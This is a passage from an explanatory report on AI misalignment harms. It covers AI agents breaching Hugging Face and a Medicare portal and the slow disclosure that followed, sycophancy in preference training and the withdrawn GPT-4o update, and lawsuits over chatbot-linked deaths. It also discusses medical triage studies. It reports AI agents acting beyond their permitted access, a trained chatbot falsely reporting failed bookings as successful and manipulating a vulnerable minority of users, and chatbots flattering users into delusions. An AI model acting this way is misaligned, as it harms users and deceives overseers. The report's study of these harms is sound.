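The known damage is small. As far as anyone can tell, the Medicare agent reached no patient records, and only 53 private images leaked. Even at Hugging Face, Transformer saw no sign of significant damage or stolen customer data, though it said the outcome could easily have been much worse. Some of the burden fell on the public. Services Australia had to close its statistics portal and move the data, and the government set up a taskforce and a review.

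Many of the agents also ran without the safeguards that protect public products, and some of the models were never meant for release, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what ChatGPT or Claude will do for an ordinary user. The cases should still be taken seriously. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 were not secret prototypes, and safeguards on a public product don't protect a hospital or a wiki if the developer runs a less restricted version in-house and that version escapes.

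The delays are more worrying than the damage. In the cases with the clearest dates, OpenAI found out quickly only when the victim had already raised the alarm:

| Incident | Agents acted | OpenAI identified it | First public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, by the Prime Minister |
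| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October, by OpenAI |

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third in August. In such cases, how reassuring it is to hear that there is "no evidence" of access to personal data depends on how complete the developer's records are. OpenAI's review alone covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs the company more than $500,000 a day.

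A developer may also know about an incident and keep quiet. Fortune relays a Reuters report in which unnamed OpenAI employees alleged that they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the German wiki, and that executives had pressured them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the attack.

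OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, voluntarily commits the company to faster disclosure. OpenAI intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, although the company may issue an early notice. The public may therefore wait much longer to hear about a model that broke into a hospital's website than about one that cheated on an internal test.

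## Why do chatbots flatter and manipulate the people who use them?

Chatbots flatter people at least partly because people reward them for it. People grade some of a chatbot's answers during training, and they often give higher marks to answers that agree with them. Similar training can also produce manipulation, although the clearest evidence for that comes from simulated users.

### How approval turns into flattery

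A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it to answer people well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method in which people compare answers and a second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then grades the first model's answers during reinforcement learning. Its score predicts what people will approve of, which is often but not always what is true or useful.

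Suppose a 61-year-old man asks a chatbot whether to move his whole pension into one fund, hoping it will say yes. The chatbot could tell him that the fund sounds promising and that he has clearly done his homework (answer A), or warn him that he could lose most of his savings (answer B). If 100 people compare the two answers, 60 of them might prefer A because it is pleasant to read and they won't see what happens to him if the fund collapses.

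A standard reward model turns that split into a gap between two scores, equal to the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training can magnify this small gap. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 58 to 1. The chatbot now flatters the man 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 people preferred the warning.

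The numbers are invented, but the effect has support. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that training a model to maximise a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem starts with preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at different stages of training, rejects that explanation in its title. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, many of which count how often a chatbot drops an answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that this mixes up how strongly the objection sways the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. The later stages of training change that firmness far more than the objection's influence.

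### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

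OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including measures of correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

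A second invented example shows how that can happen. The scores are out of 10:

| | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 5 | 8 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 9 | 4 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 80% | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The answers are the same in both totals. Only the weights have changed, and the flattering answer now wins.

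OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had helped cause the problem.

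This was misalignment as well as a failed safeguard. Nobody had asked for the flattery, OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it, and the previous version had behaved better. However, the company's explanation is an "early assessment" and doesn't include an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block launches over issues such as deception and personality, even when the test numbers looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

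### Manipulating the 2%

Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings can teach it worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play users and rate the answers of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then retrained the model on those ratings over several rounds.

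In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of drug use, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them. The original model had gone through safety training and rarely did such things.

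Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behavior earns a model the highest total score when a few users reward something different from the rest. It is also manipulation, because the chatbot exploited a weakness in particular people.

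The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. In the 2% experiment, the chatbot scored no worse than before training, because the average score hid the harm to a few users.

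No real people took part in the experiment, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. The experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it is not evidence that any company's chatbot has learned to do it.

### Taking sides in a quarrel

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person has no say in the advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side.

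Cheng, Lee and colleagues first gave 11 models more than 11,500 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. According to the 2025 preprint, the tests ran between March and August 2025 and covered GPT-5 and several older models, so these were not the newest systems.

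The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

People who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a reply about an imagined dilemma. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

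Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Those who learned that their advice came from an AI system trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but were influenced just as much.

This is good evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgment. But the experiments compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and included no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the missing apologies may not have been owed. The ratings also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone.

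### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, looked for signs of such harm in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to label the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private chats. The labels covered three risks, which the team calls "disempowerment potential": that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions.

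A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. These last two rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

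Claude risked distorting people's beliefs most often through sycophancy, and less often by inventing facts. In some conversations it answered users' stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". It often judged people after hearing only one side, and told users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written and regretted it, typically with comments such as "It wasn't me".

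Such behaviour is hard to train away because people can mark down a misleading answer only if they find out that it misled them. In separate data from Claude's feedback buttons, users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Their approval was still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, and many of those conversations contained expressions of regret.

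A better reward model may avoid making the problem worse. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and it did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

The study covers one company's users and looks at each conversation separately, and its labels are imperfect. It measures sycophancy and dependence, not manipulation, since users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were using the feedback buttons.

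### Persuasion and its cost in accuracy

A persuasive chatbot tries to change people's minds instead of telling them they are right, as a sycophantic one does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to take, so the persuasion itself was not misalignment. They measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

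The most persuasive tactic was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also built a reward model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind the most. This works much like training on approval, but it uses a change of opinion instead of a thumbs-up, and a company could use purchases instead. In open models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

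Accuracy can also fall when a developer updates a model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

The study measured persuasion and accuracy but did not test separately for manipulation, so the models' false claims do not prove that they were manipulating people. Of all the claims, 81% were accurate. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

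*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. In the same experiments, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did because it wrote faster and at greater length. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters.

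Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation, and few voters would give a political chatbot that much time.

### Is flattery getting better?

Persuasion can do good. In a 2024 experiment cited by Cheng and colleagues, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In the contest with human persuaders, some models were also more accurate on average than the people they competed against. These findings are a fair reply to people who object to all persuasive AI, but they don't excuse flattery, because a chatbot has to disagree with someone to correct a false belief.

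Another defence, that users want agreement and are entitled to it, is only partly right. People often need comfort more than criticism, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser is not harmful in itself. But a thumbs-up records what someone wanted at that moment. The man with the pension wanted good advice as well as a pleasant answer, and his wife, who depends on the same savings, had no chance to rate it.

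Developers have worked on the problem since 2025, with mixed results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and sycophancy neither rose nor clearly fell over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48.

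*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations and also checked whether they were too cold towards the user. With ordinary instructions, the rate of sycophantic failures ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate for every model, but it also made them colder:

| Model | Sycophantic failures, before and after | Cold failures, before and after |
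|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 0.9% → 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 41.8% |

These models can evidently answer without flattery, since changing their instructions is enough to make them do so. Their flattery therefore looks more like misalignment than a lack of ability. A model can also avoid flattery without being cold. With ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra flattered users about as rarely as Grok 4.6 did, but Grok was too cold 26.4% of the time and Astra almost never was.

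A chatbot that scores well on one test may score badly on another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one benchmark that measures how quickly a model gives way under repeated pressure and another that tests for excessive support of the user's self-image. A developer could fix either fault and leave the other in place. An average score could also hide the problem if a chatbot had learned to manipulate only a few of its users, as the one in the 2024 experiment did.

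## Have chatbots contributed to deaths, delusions and violence?

Chatbots have very probably reinforced some people's delusions, and they may have contributed to deaths. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, and no court has yet found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths described here. Nobody knows how many of these people would have died anyway.

### Three teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August and filed his ChatGPT conversations as evidence. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it then encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his mother. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also allege OpenAI had the technology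 to stop such conversations, but used it to block requests for copyrighted material and not conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied in November 2025 that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its warnings by claiming to be creating a fictional character, and that he broke its terms of use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because it also means that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and the conversations still continued. OpenAI has admitted more generally that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

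Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) notes that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case without deciding whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

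The most recent of the three cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is weak evidence, since any conversation about Greek ethics might use both words. The full transcripts could show who first brought up death and how ChatGPT responded, which matters much more.

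### A victim who was not the user

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted hours of videos of his ChatGPT conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the chatbot telling him that he was not mentally ill and had been chosen for a divine purpose. It also agreed with his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

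Adams' estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested her son see a mental health professional, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week before releasing GPT-4o. The videos cannot confirm or refute these allegations. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking but did not address the allegations in its first statement. Collins and colleagues note that the public chats include no conversation about killing his mother or himself. The estate says that OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history.

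This is the strongest public evidence that a chatbot reinforced a delusion about someone who was later killed. Police reports of Soelberg's alcohol problems and suicide threats go back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not start his troubles. But it may have made him more certain that his mother was an enemy. Adams never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know what it was telling her son.

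Sycophancy probably led ChatGPT to behave this way. The behaviour looks more like misalignment than a lack of skill, because nobody had asked ChatGPT to endanger her and later versions of the model handle delusions better.

Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI. Federal judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue alongside the one brought by Adams' estate. In remarks quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he separated the question of whether the model caused Adams' death from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The same conversations could have contributed to one death and not the other.

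### Misuse, warnings and a false promise

Other violent cases look more like misuse, in which the user wants to do harm. In Wales, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons before he murdered his mother in October 2025. The chatbot refused at first, but its safeguard failed when he claimed to be writing a book, and it answered.

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Seven victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design is dangerous and that the company chose not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).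 The second allegation concerns a decision made by people, not the behaviour of a model.

In a California case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that ChatGPT had caused his behaviour.

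A chatbot can also endanger someone who has no violent or suicidal thoughts. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had been having episodes of confusion, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had manipulated him by repeatedly telling him that it was a real woman and inviting him to an address in New York.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

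*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe, especially for children, when they were harmful. For example, the states say the products encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

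These eight suits should not count as eight independent investigations, because the states coordinated them and share lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages. A state might also prove that OpenAI misled parents without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

The other five complaints came from private plaintiffs. One was the Habib case, and another was a proposed class action over children's data. Two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law says both are recovering. It expects their cases and the Habib case to join a group of lawsuits that a California court is handling together. The group had twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California Superior Court's *Order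 Re* (2026) lists Raine and the suit over Adams' death among them.

### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The last column of this table assumes that the shares have stayed the same as ChatGPT has grown:

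| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People in October 2025 | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The signs are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the estimates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.035% of users as possibly psychotic or manic, half of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false alarms. The method could also miss people who hide their distress. Most importantly, the figures cover people who seemed to be in distress while using ChatGPT and don't measure how many of them it harmed.

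OpenAI has since reported that, in its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These results don't update its estimates of how many users are in distress.

In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such results are easy to misread. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure that appears to come from this test.

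### How many would have died anyway?

About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 2,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. The real number could be higher or lower, since ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, nationality and health.

Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT about their despair. Lawyers and journalists could therefore find many deaths that followed disturbing conversations even if the conversations had made no difference. Such cases alone don't prove that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

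But the base rate doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If they raised or lowered their users' risk of suicide by just 1%, about 1,080 more or fewer people would die each year. National suicide rates often change by more than that for other reasons, so either effect could go unnoticed. Chatbots could also push some people towards suicide while talking a larger number out of it. Total deaths would then fall, even though chatbots had contributed to some of them.

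### What could show an effect?

Transcripts can show whether a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what that person would have done without it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her chat history can't show whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had the chatbot, so it can't establish whether using it made her less likely to get help.

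The evidence that a chatbot contributed to a delusion is stronger if the delusion begins after heavy use, grows with it and fades when the person stops. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes how 21 days of conversations convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. His case is more suggestive than Soelberg's because he had no known earlier illness. But heavy use can also be a symptom of illness, since people in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is always available.

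Trials can separate cause from effect, but suicide is too rare for them to measure realistically. About one in 10,000 typical people would be expected to die by suicide in a year, so researchers would need to follow about 1.1 million people in each of two groups for a year to see 100 suicides per group. They also could not ethically give anyone a chatbot they believed to be dangerous. They have to study outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and symptoms instead.

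**Population data** could cover enough people, but the effect would have to be large or long-lasting to be detectable. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, was available for about four days to as many as 500 million weekly users. At the global rate, about 490 of them would have died by suicide in those four days anyway. A 10% increase would mean 49 more deaths, only about twice the typical random variation. To detect even that, researchers would have to link ChatGPT accounts to death records. Comparing users over months or years would be more promising, but researchers would need OpenAI's data.

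### What trials have found

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that produced the best-known trial of dependence on chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

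This does not prove that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers did not assign people to light or heavy use, so lonely people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Based on the study, safety researchers at OpenAI suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months. The criticism was partly fair, but a break reminder is inexpensive and easy to test, so the company did not need conclusive evidence before trying one.

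Other experiments favour chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use, but a week is too short to show what happens to someone who relies on a companion for a year.

There is also good evidence that a chatbot designed as a treatment can help. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested one called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access for four weeks. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and both groups improved more than people on a waiting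 list.

The comparison with a waiting list probably overstates Therabot's benefit, since people who receive any attention often improve more than those still waiting. The researchers had also built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations so that they could step in. Their results show that a supervised chatbot can help people with mental illness, but not that ChatGPT helps people who use it alone.

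Evidence on delusions is much weaker, because researchers cannot ethically try to make people psychotic. They mostly test how models respond to simulated patients or difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. However, these experts agreed only 71–77% of the time. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the MIT lab also found the newer model significantly better in simulated crises. These tests suggest that GPT-4o could have responded better, but they do not show how many people its answers harmed.

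### Children and people who are already ill

A history of mental illness makes it harder to show that a chatbot made the difference, and OpenAI relies on this in the Raine case. But the chatbot may still have contributed, because someone who is already suicidal or delusional may be especially easy to influence. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI estimates that hundreds of thousands of its users may be in a similarly fragile state each week, so they are a foreseeable part of its audience.

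Children are often less able to judge a chatbot's advice, and they may be using it without a parent's knowledge. Character.AI responded in November 2025 by ending open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT but added protections, including an age-prediction system, parental controls, and a version with stricter limits, described in its *ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

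Early evidence suggests that these protections work poorly. When OpenAI announced the teen version, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for proof that it worked. Their organisation, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, later tested the product, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that the alerts have also failed to reach parents.

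Even a well-designed alert would mostly flag people who were not about to die by suicide. If all of the roughly 2,100 users expected to die by suicide in a given week were among the 1.8 million who showed signs of suicidal planning, only about 1 in 860 of the people flagged would die that week. Many of the others would still need help, but calling the police about all of them would frighten many people and might teach them to hide their thoughts. A gentler response is to refer people to crisis lines, as ChatGPT is meant to do with 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the UK, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

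OpenAI sends conversations about plans to hurt other people to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence campaigns but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The Raines allege that an automated system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages during that period and that nobody acted on the warnings.

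## What happens when patients and doctors rely on AI?

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can end up no better informed than people who search the web, even when the chatbot could have identified the problem from a full description. When doctors rely on AI, it can put mistakes into their patients' records, and the doctors may lose skills they no longer practise.

### Why patients miss good answers

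*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

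The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
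| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About 43% |

The 47% is estimated from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbots therefore made people worse at working out what might be wrong, but made no detectable difference to what they decided to do. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

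The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, mainly because they had too little information about the case. Users included no more than about half of those correct suggestions in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

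The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would ask whether a headache came on suddenly, but a patient who doesn't know this matters may write only that their head hurts. Some users asked leading questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the answers they could get.

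Most of this is poor design rather than misalignment. Nothing had led the models away from the right answer, but they often replied before asking enough questions. They also made plain errors. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and had no real pain or fear to guide them. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much better. But higher test scores may not help patients much. Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on medical exam questions was a poor predictor of how well people did when using it. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, these named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios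 real people would struggle with.

### How urgently to seek care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the service advised patients to seek care in 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions.

In a study led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did well on what Ramaswamy called "textbook emergencies", such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It also overestimated the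 urgency of some cases, advising about 65% of patients with non-urgent problems to see a doctor.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives 35% and 48% as the error rates for non-urgent cases and emergencies, but these appear to be the percentages that ChatGPT Health got right. The 52% error rate for emergencies comes from a stress test, not ordinary use, and testing 16 versions of one emergency provides less evidence than testing 16 different emergencies would.

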